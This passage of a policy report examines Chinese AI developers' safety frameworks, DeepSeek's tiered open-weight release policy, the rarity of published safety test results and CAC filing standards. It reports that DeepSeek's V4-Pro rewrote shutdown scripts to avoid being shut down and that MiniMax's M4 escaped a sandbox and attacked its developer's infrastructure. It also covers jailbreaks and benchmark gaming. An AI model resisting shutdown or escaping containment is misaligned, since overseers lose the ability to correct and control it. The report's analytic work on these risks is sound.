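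These scores are fairly generous, since they include credit for practices at Zhipu that nobody outside the company has confirmed. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D-minus overall, the highest grade for any Chinese company, with Zhipu scoring slightly higher.

Zhipu's decision to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights is the kind of caution clause IV requires, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeded one. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and called its safeguards weak, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). Anthropic is a competitor, so its judgment may be biased, but the finding is another reason not to score Zhipu higher on clause III.

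Asked in the survey whether it had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) safe and controllable, Zhipu answered that it had an internal plan. It said it had not published the plan because the field was developing fast and the solutions were still uncertain. This would be a poor excuse for not publishing a safety framework, a related document, because the Seoul text acknowledges that the science is changing and allows companies to revise their approach as long as they explain the changes publicly.

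### The record outside China

METR's early list shows that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, although xAI's was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. Zhipu was one of six signatories that had published nothing, along with MiniMax, 01.AI, France's Mistral, the US company Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

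Some companies published something without keeping their pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a US watchdog group, examined the original sixteen signatories just after the Paris summit and found that most, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge.

The Chinese signatories still did worse than the rest. None of the three had published a framework, compared with 12 of the other 17. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only days before the deadline, but that excuse weakens as time passes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later comparison, still listed 12 published policies, none of them Chinese. AI Frontiers also concluded that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and called compliance patchy worldwide.

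By 2026, Western companies also had legal reasons to publish frameworks. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Western companies' better record therefore no longer reflects only how seriously they take a voluntary promise. Mistral, which signed in Seoul and is based in the European Union, still had no framework in July 2026 and came last in the index.

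Even among the companies that published early, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development when a model approaches a danger threshold, according to Axios' report on the index, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, an exception that is not in the Seoul text. The text does allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a company can weaken its promise openly and still claim to respect the procedure.

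Unlike with Zhipu, outsiders could see these companies retreat. Reviewers could compare Anthropic's old policy with its new one and criticise the change, but Zhipu had published no policy for them to compare. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed in Seoul, has since gone further than Zhipu had by that July. In December 2026, it published a policy with risk tiers and a procedure for approving releases, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

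## Company safety frameworks and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek's policy is easier to judge with a checklist of what a company safety framework should contain. A complete one has seven parts. Suppose a developer is worried that criminals will use its next model to break into hospital computers:

- Named risks: the developer lists cyberattacks among the dangers it will examine.
- Thresholds: it decides in advance what would be too dangerous, such as a model that can break into a typical hospital network without expert help.
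- Tests: it builds a copy of such a network and has the model attack it.
- Mitigations: it removes hacking material from the training data, or watches for suspicious users.
- A condition for stopping: if the model still gets in, the developer doesn't release it.
- Someone with authority: a committee or executive can block the release, even if the sales team objects.
- Outside checks: an independent team repeats the tests, or confirms that the company followed its own policy.

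The parts of a safety framework depend on one another. A threshold achieves little unless passing it triggers a response, and a committee can't decide much without test results. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) also suggests separate limits on open-sourcing a model, the most consequential decision for many Chinese developers.

### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a template for company safety policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says they meant it as an example for developers to adopt.

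The template uses red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is getting close to one. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed basic testing for models below the line and more rigorous checks for models above it. Under the July 2025 framework, a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on development or public release.

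In biology, for example, a model crosses a red line if it lowers "barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To see how close a model is, testers use question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills. A high score doesn't show that a novice could turn the model's answers into a weapon, so someone still has to judge whether the model has crossed the line.

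The laboratory applied the framework to existing models that same month. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones across seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people. AI Frontiers called this work a significant step forward for Chinese risk evaluation, but still considered such evaluation far less developed in China than in the US and Britain.

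Version 1.5 of the framework, an incremental update, groups risks partly by their source, according to AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. For example, misuse comes from malicious people outside the company, while loss of control comes from the model itself. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

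On paper, the Shanghai framework covers most of the checklist: named risks, thresholds, tests, mitigations and a point at which to stop. It cannot provide the authority or outside checks the list also calls for, because only a company can give someone the power to block its releases or let outsiders examine its unreleased models.

The framework has state backing but isn't binding, so it affects only companies that choose to borrow from it. Unlike the CAC, the laboratory doesn't register AI services, and it can't fine a company or postpone a launch. When its researchers put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion, the developers didn't have to respond. A regulator could change this by writing the red lines into a compulsory standard, or by asking about them when a company registers a service.

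DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Ideas from a state-backed laboratory have therefore reached a company's release rules. This is evidence that specialists, more than officials, influenced the policy. The laboratory's co-author, Concordia AI, describes itself as independent.

### DeepSeek's four risks and two release channels

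DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on its website on 3 December 2026. The company calls the policy an internal framework for assessing and managing its models' "systemic risks", according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) describes these as large-scale dangers from powerful capabilities that people can use for good or harm. The European Union's AI Act, which places duties on developers of the most capable models, also uses the term "systemic risk".

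DeepSeek's policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek is concerned that AI makes attacks easier for people who would otherwise lack the skill, for example by helping them design a weapon. Harmful manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception. Loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves without human help.

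DeepSeek also argues that the danger a model poses depends on its tendencies, the resources it can use and where it is deployed, as well as its capabilities, according to the Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. For example, a model that can deceive users but shows no inclination to do so is different from one that deceives them regularly. DeepSeek's tests therefore cover capabilities, tendencies and the effectiveness of mitigations, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

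DeepSeek reviews hosted services and open weights separately, so a model that passes the review for the company's app and API doesn't automatically qualify for open-weight release. Because people who download the weights can run them without the filters on DeepSeek's servers, the company promises to test every open-weight candidate without those filters in all four risk areas.

Testing the model without filters is one of the policy's strongest features. If DeepSeek tested only the filtered version, it could get reassuring results that didn't apply to the model people download and use. An unfiltered test may still understate the danger if the testers don't also retrain the model, as an attacker could.

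### The three tiers

Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models available through an API. It compares them separately in each risk area because a model with unremarkable overall scores could still be among the best at hacking.

| Tier | Model's capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
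|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, mitigations, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, an internal written record of it, and the ethics committee's approval |

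In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek judges whether the risk that remains after mitigation is acceptable. If it isn't, the company can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global. They come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. China's 2023 trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which also require committees to have at least seven members, may have influenced the committee's design.

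### An invented model

DeepSeek relies on expert judgment to assess a model's dangerous abilities in each risk area, and it has no fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Best closed model | Heron | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

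Heron is weaker than the best open-weight model in three areas, but its hacking score puts it in L2. DeepSeek therefore has to consider what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy. Filters on the company's servers don't apply to downloaded copies, so DeepSeek needs a mitigation that stays with the weights, such as retraining Heron without its most dangerous hacking data. It also considers offering the model through its API first. The committee then decides whether to approve the release of the weights. In the meantime, DeepSeek could launch Heron in its app if the model passed the separate review for hosted services.

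If further training raised Heron's hacking score to 86, it would move to L3. DeepSeek could then publish the weights only if its analysis showed that the remaining risk was far enough below the red line. Suppose the red line is a model that lets an amateur shut down a city's power supply. If Heron could do this in the company's simulations, DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private or remove the ability. If Heron failed at most of the necessary steps, the committee might consider the margin sufficient.

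### How much the policy constrains DeepSeek

A model's tier can fall when other companies release better models. If Heron has its original hacking score of 70 and Moonshot publishes weights that score 72 the day before DeepSeek's committee meets, Heron drops from L2 to L1. It then no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although its abilities haven't changed. A better closed model from a US company could also move an L3 model down to L2.

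This design is sensible in that criminals who can already download a better hacking model gain little from a slightly worse one. Tse and colleagues also recommend judging open releases by the extra risk they add. But the reasoning assumes that the stronger model was safe to release. If one company publishes a dangerous model by mistake, DeepSeek can treat every weaker model as L1. If all developers followed DeepSeek's rule, their releases could also keep lowering the scrutiny applied to one another's next models. A fixed red line for every tier would prevent this.

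The policy might not have slowed DeepSeek's recent releases. A week before publishing it, the company received an assessment of V4-Pro, its August model, from the consultancy Concordia AI. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model's dangerous capabilities weaker than those of the best open-weight models in all five areas tested. If DeepSeek's own evaluators agreed, V4-Pro would be in L1 in every area.

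Concordia AI also found that V4-Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. The 40 percent figure should be treated with some caution because the model often recognised that it was being tested. DeepSeek tests models' tendencies, but the tiers are based on capabilities, so a model with limited abilities can be in L1 for loss of control and still tend to resist shutdown.

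Outsiders will find it hardest to check the L3 decisions. DeepSeek promises to document the safety margin internally but does not commit to publishing the full analysis. It does promise to state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. Outsiders can check that a card includes this information, but if DeepSeek says only that the margin was sufficient, they won't know how large it was or what attacks the testers tried.

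The policy is also public only as a summary. A longer internal version might contain detailed thresholds, or it might leave most decisions to the committee. Giving a committee clear authority is better than a general promise to be responsible. However, the committee's members are mainly DeepSeek employees, including management and product staff who may want a release to go ahead, and inviting outside experts is optional.

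None of the reports on the policy mentions a compulsory outside audit, but the assessment of V4-Pro is some evidence that DeepSeek will accept outside scrutiny. Although DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, Concordia AI says that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek couldn't change the findings, and that its fee didn't depend on them. Concordia AI tested the model through an API. An audit of the policy would require more access, because the auditor would have to check whether DeepSeek put models in the right tiers and whether the committee's decisions followed the evidence.

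The assessment also departed from DeepSeek's earlier secrecy. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation, with no details of its scope or timing.

DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the risk is unacceptable, which is a clearer promise than anything in the alliance pledge it signed in 2024. But the condition, as reported, applies to releases, not training, so a company could keep making a model more capable and use it internally after deciding not to release it. 刘 reported that OpenAI had recently paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. She also questioned whether companies will keep their promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have faced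 such a conflict.

### DeepSeek's case for open weights

DeepSeek doesn't want its policy to end open releases. It argues that open weights speed up academic research, support economic innovation and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. It also expects open weights to help defenders. A hospital's security team could run a model on its own computers to look for security flaws without sending sensitive information to another company. Researchers could also use the weights to build safety tools.

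Tse and colleagues add that some safety research is impossible through an API. Studying how a model represents deception internally, for example, requires access to its parameters. Open weights also make it easier to adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and they spread control over AI beyond a few companies and countries.

Weaker models offer most of these benefits too. A university that studies deception might learn almost as much from last year's model as from one that can break into power grids. Defenders have a stronger case for needing the newest model, since an old one may miss flaws that an attacker's new model can find. But attackers get the weights at the same time as defenders, and finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it on every affected computer.

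Publishing weights is also irreversible. Tse and colleagues point out that even harmless retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and that later fixes work only if downstream users install them. But they note that running and retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This limits the risk from amateurs much more than the risk from criminal groups or governments.

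DeepSeek's separate review of weights is a reasonable response to these arguments, because it lets the company offer a risky model through its API while keeping the weights private. The company also has commercial reasons for openness, since free weights have helped make it famous and businesses that adopt its models may later pay for its services.

### Other developers

DeepSeek appears to be the only one of the seven main Chinese developers with its own published safety framework. Of the others, Zhipu comes closest. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI published the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, to which three Zhipu employees contributed. The document is a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and shows how to adapt it for developers who lose control of their models after release.

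It uses version 2.0's red and yellow lines but recommends more cautious triggers for open weights. Developers should decide how cautious to be by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society could cope. A model that finds software flaws would need a wider safety margin if hospitals took months to install fixes.

The document omits loss of control from its list of risks, although the red lines it adopts include it. Tse and colleagues explain that they found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. This is debatable, because a developer can shut down a misbehaving model on its own servers but not copies on other people's. DeepSeek tests open-weight candidates for loss of control.

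The guide covers much of the checklist, but it is advice to the whole field and not a promise about Zhipu's own models. Zhipu could turn it into a company framework by adopting the thresholds and giving someone the authority to enforce them.

Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance do not appear to have published comparable policies. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have placed limits on particular releases, but those decisions don't commit them to treat later models the same way. Some of the companies may also have internal rules.

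ByteDance has reportedly created a department for AI data and safety, at the same level as Douyin and Seed, which develops ByteDance's models. According to TechNode, its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. Its reported work is to find, generate and clean training data, set standards for it and check its quality.

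This work can contribute to safety, for example if a data team removes instructions for making pathogens from the training data or detects tampering with it. But most data work is meant to make models more capable, and the reported duties don't include testing for dangerous abilities or deciding whether to release a model. The department's high rank could give it influence if ByteDance added those duties. For now, the department is better evidence of how much ByteDance values data than of a safety framework.

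## What companies publish about testing each model

A company can publish thorough tests of a particular model without having a safety framework, or have a good framework and publish no tests. DeepSeek's policy, for example, contains no test results. Before people decide whether to use DeepSeek's V4-Pro, they need safety results for that model, such as how often it refuses to write malware. V4-Pro came out in August 2026 and Concordia AI's assessment of it in late November, so any hospital that adopted the model on the first day had to decide without that assessment.

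### SemiAnalysis's count

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety test results. It covered the seven main developers, Baidu and the start-up StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of Reuters' story, gives the main figures. The Russian security site SecurityLab also reports how many results were published late.

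| Releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases | 857 | 100% |
| With a safety result matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With a result only after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine results published promptly and the 16 published late leave six of the 31 without a stated timing. Another 13 releases are in neither the group with matched results nor the group with no disclosure. Perhaps their developers published something about safety that was too general to count.

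According to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of the Reuters story, SemiAnalysis counted only "specific results tied to a named model". The results could cover harmful answers, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A refusal rate for a named model would count, unlike a launch post's mention of "rigorous safety testing".

This is a sensible definition, but the percentages depend heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, so the total must include many minor versions. Alibaba released eight Qwen3 models at once in April 2025, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. If it had published a safety result for only the largest, and each size counted as a separate release, it would have reported results for one release in eight.

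If two-thirds of the 857 releases were minor versions, about 286 main releases would remain. If all 31 results belonged to those main releases, 11 percent of them would have a safety result, and 3 percent would have one by launch. These shares are about three times the published ones but still very low. Smaller versions also sometimes need their own tests, because compressing or retraining a model can weaken its refusals.

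The long period covered also lowers the share, since few developers anywhere published safety tests in 2021. But the record is barely better for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. SecurityLab reports that 93 percent of reasoning model releases had no published safety results, even though these models are mostly recent and include many of the companies' most capable ones.

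Even the disclosures published promptly were often thin. Only four of the nine covered behavioural safety, meaning how the model responds to harmful requests or attempts to manipulate it. Only three documents reported tests for hacking or biological capabilities, and Zhipu's document on GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of these. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together, according to ПРАЙМ, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish such reports.

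The late results took a median of 42 days to appear, and the slowest took 349. A late result can still be useful for a hosted model, because the developer can add a filter or withdraw the service. But 42 days is enough time for many people to download and modify an open-weight model.

Company size doesn't explain much of this. A large group such as Alibaba releases many small models, so the share it documents can be low even if it documents its flagships well. A start-up with few models can raise its share with one good report. Zhipu, which came closest to a full capability evaluation, is far smaller than Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance.

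### DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*

The best-known safety evaluation by a Chinese developer accompanied a paper on DeepSeek's R1 model that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. DeepSeek had released the model for download on 20 January, nearly eight months earlier.

Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek compared R1 with DeepSeek's V3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used public benchmarks that test for problems such as social bias and compliance with harmful requests. They also wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on 28 kinds of harm, and tested the models' safety in 50 languages.

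DeepSeek tested R1 both with and without an external "risk control system", which checks a conversation for risky keywords, then has V3 judge whether to block the answer. DeepSeek rated R1's safety without the system as moderate, similar to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and found that R1 did considerably better with it. People who download R1 don't get the system, so DeepSeek advised them to add something similar.

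Every model gave unsafe answers more often under jailbreak attacks, and the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were the most vulnerable. The researchers acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability could make those plans more practical. They also warned that further training could remove the model's protections.

DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing results that made its own model look vulnerable. But the tests mainly measured whether R1 would give harmful answers. They provided little information about how much those answers would help someone who wanted to build a weapon, or whether R1 would resist human control. A model that refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests can still be very dangerous if it gives expert answers to the other 5 percent.

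Elizabeth Gibney, a reporter for *Nature*, wrote that DeepSeek had added information about the model's safety in response to the journal's peer reviewers. Peer review therefore seems to have prompted some disclosure that no Chinese rule required. Most models never go through peer review, though, and by the time a journal has finished reviewing a model, its developer has usually released a better one.

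### Technical reports and launch documents

Developers more often describe new models in technical reports, which are long papers on how they built and trained the models and how the models perform. Reports from 2025 varied widely in their safety content. The "alignment" benchmarks in Alibaba's Qwen3 report measured how well the models followed instructions, wrote, and matched users' preferences. The report gave no results on how the models responded to dangerous requests.

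Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5 includes results from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. The model scored about 90 percent. SafetyBench tests whether a model can recognise the safe answer, not whether it will refuse a persistent user. A model could correctly mark "don't mix these chemicals" as the safe choice and later explain how to mix them.

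Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 was better in this respect. Its testers sent the model harmful requests, some of them disguised in code or introduced gradually over a conversation, and compared the results with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. The tests covered misuse by ordinary users but did not measure whether K2 had dangerous expertise.

Companies' disclosures in 2026 have focused more on hacking, including Zhipu's for GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Concordia AI's assessment provides the most detailed evidence on V4-Pro's safety.

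MiniMax made the most striking disclosure in December, when it announced its M4 model. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), the company said M4 had broken modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks. M4 had also found and fixed many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. In other tests, it combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and to attack MiniMax's infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its internal defences.

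This is much more informative than a refusal rate, because defenders can learn from it what the model can do. But the company has a commercial interest in impressing people, and a claim that its model broke modern encryption is good advertising as well as a warning. To judge the danger, outsiders would also need to know how often the attacks succeeded, how much help the model had and whether it attempted any of them without instructions.

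The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Alibaba more open than its peers about misalignment propensity, meaning a model's tendency to deceive people or act against their wishes. This subject is closer to the loss-of-control risk that Chinese leaders have begun to mention than most of what the other companies publish.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's July 2026 index covers more than published test results, but it helps show where disclosure is weakest. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the experts was Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The table compares the three Chinese companies with Anthropic, which ranked first.

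| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D− | D− | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D− | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− | B+ |

Risk assessment is the area that deals most directly with testing individual models. Three of its six indicators concern internal testing: whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to bring them out, and whether it runs human uplift trials. In an uplift trial, researchers might give one group of novices a chatbot and another only a search engine, then compare how well each group plans a laboratory procedure. The other three indicators cover independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before launch,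 and rewards for people who report flaws.

The Chinese companies did better on current harms, a category that includes several public safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking. Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher in this category than Meta, which got a D-minus, and xAI, which got an F. So their models seem to behave reasonably well in everyday use compared with some US rivals' models, but the evidence on severe risks is much weaker.

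The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. They also criticized the companies for "complete passivity" in leaving the most serious risks to government guidance.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave both Zhipu and DeepSeek an overall grade of F. Both had risen to a D by December 2025, but by July 2026 Zhipu had fallen to a D-minus, still above its summer 2025 grade, and DeepSeek was back to an F. Alibaba received a D-minus in both December and July.

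A company's grade can fall without the company becoming more careless. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and OpenAI and xAI also scored lower. The timing of DeepSeek's publications may also have lowered its grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, less than two months after the *Nature* paper. The risk assessment grade concerns a company's current flagship model, so an evaluation of R1 counted for less by the following summer. The July index was too early to cover GLM-5.3, M4 and DeepSeek's policy.

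In its summer 2025 edition, the institute acknowledged another limitation, that its grading rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less established in Chinese corporate culture. This is a fair objection to treating the grades as a measure of model safety, but a weaker one to the openness grades, because people who use Chinese models abroad need the information regardless of Chinese custom.

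### Unpublished tests

SemiAnalysis acknowledged that a company may test a model without publishing the results. DeepSeek reportedly did this with its frontier risk evaluation in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Zhipu has worked with CAICT. CAICT tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models in July 2025 but left most of its results anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register models for testing in June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

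The Chinese technology outlet LeiTech questions how useful published safety reports are, comparing them to AnTuTu, a popular speed test for phones. AnTuTu was useful until manufacturers found that high scores won applause at product launches and some began tuning their phones for the test. An AI company could similarly train a model to refuse the exact requests in a public benchmark but still answer slightly different ones.

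These are good reasons not to assume that the 813 releases without a disclosure were all untested. The risk of gaming, however, calls for better disclosure, with unfamiliar questions and outside testers, rather than none. Developers also routinely publish long tables of coding and mathematics scores on launch day, so they have the time and staff to report results when they want to. If a company has tested a model for dangerous capabilities and found little, publishing a summary would take almost no effort. A company that found a serious problem has a better reason to hold back details, since a full account could help attackers, but it could still report how severe the problem was and what it did about it.

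SemiAnalysis's count is therefore strong evidence that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, but only weak evidence about how much they test. Outsiders also cannot assume that regulators receive a separate result for every model. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out that the many DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models released in 2025 appear in the state registry as three entries.

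## Filings only regulators see and disclosures only in Chinese

The registry with those three entries belongs to the CAC. To register a service, a company tests it and gives the regulator a report that the public doesn't see. If these reports contain serious work on weapons, hacking or loss of control, outsiders who rely on published results are underrating Chinese developers.

### Who has to file

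China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must file if its service also has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means it could spread opinions or help people organise. A general chatbot easily qualifies, but a tool that a bank offers only to its own staff does not.

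The company applies to its provincial CAC office, which forwards the application to the national office, according to a guide from the Guangzhou city government. If the application succeeds, the service gets a number and is added to a public list. Apps that use an already filed model through its API need only registration, a simpler procedure. If a travel company builds a trip planner on Qwen, for example, Alibaba files the model and the travel company registers the planner.

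By the end of October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They completed 133 of those filings and 224 of those registrations in September and October.

Developers who only publish weights appear to be exempt from both procedures. Article 2 of the measures excludes companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering a service to the public in China. A start-up could therefore upload a model to Hugging Face without filing anything. The main developers do file, because they also run apps or APIs in China, but the filing covers the service and not downloaded copies. The rules are stricter when a company installs a model on customers' phones, because it must then include a keyword filter and keep it up to date.

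### What the company tests

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, contains the detailed requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is formally only a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing. Its predecessor, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024), contains nearly the same tests.

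A company starts with its training data. Before collecting text from a website, it checks a sample and must reject the site if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Reviewers later read at least 4,000 items from the training data, and at least 96 percent of those must be clean.

The company then writes its test questions. The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups, with a minimum number of questions for each risk.

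| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 140 |
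| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate medical information | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the rest of the required 2,000 as it likes. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and has people check the answers, then does the same with automated tools. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company must test the model's answers before any filter changes them, so the results are also relevant to people who download the weights.

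In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The second sample comes from a bank that includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so to pass, a model has to discuss China in an acceptable way rather than decline to discuss it.

The test has two weaknesses. The company writes its own questions, and the pass rate is an average over all the risks. If 20 of a company's 2,000 questions concern danger to someone's health, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. The model could answer all ten badly and lose only one percentage point.

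Under TC260-003, the company could do the assessment itself or hire someone else. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part, which at least made those people answerable to the regulator.

### Politics, weapons and loss of control

Only three of the 31 risks are directly political: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or China's image. But they belong to the group with the strictest requirements. Companies must list at least 200 banned keywords for each risk in that group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for the other three groups.

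None of the 31 risks mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A careful company could put a question about nerve agents under terrorism, or one about malware under "other content prohibited by laws", but it doesn't have to. The 2025 standard covers cybersecurity only to protect the model itself. For instance, companies must look for hidden backdoors and watch for attempts to steal data, but they don't have to check whether the model could help someone launch a cyberattack on a hospital.

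In its 2024 document, TC260 did tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and companies had to assess themselves only against chapters 5 to 8, so even then a company could complete its report without mentioning weapons.

The 2025 standard omits the passage. The drafters may have thought TC260's non-binding Governance Framework was a better place for such risks. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard, but there is no evidence that they asked for the change.

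In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found no national standard, binding or recommended, that explicitly addressed frontier AI risks. A draft from Shanghai came closer, listing malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible high-risk capabilities. But the only capability it said developers should evaluate was assistance with cyberattacks, such as phishing and password cracking.

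### The regulator's tests and the public list

The CAC also tests models with its own questions before approving them, and politics seems to be its priority there too, judging by Matt Sheehan's account. It does not appear to publish the questions, its scoring or the names of services that failed.

The public gets a list of approved services. An app must also display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Apple has begun to collect similar information through a page, added in November 2026, where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, as TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reported. Users can therefore check that a service has a number, but they can't find out whether the model scored 90 percent or 99 percent.

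It is also unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. Its translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubted that regulators could enforce the more demanding parts, because competition is fierce and companies replace their models quickly.

### CAICT's tests

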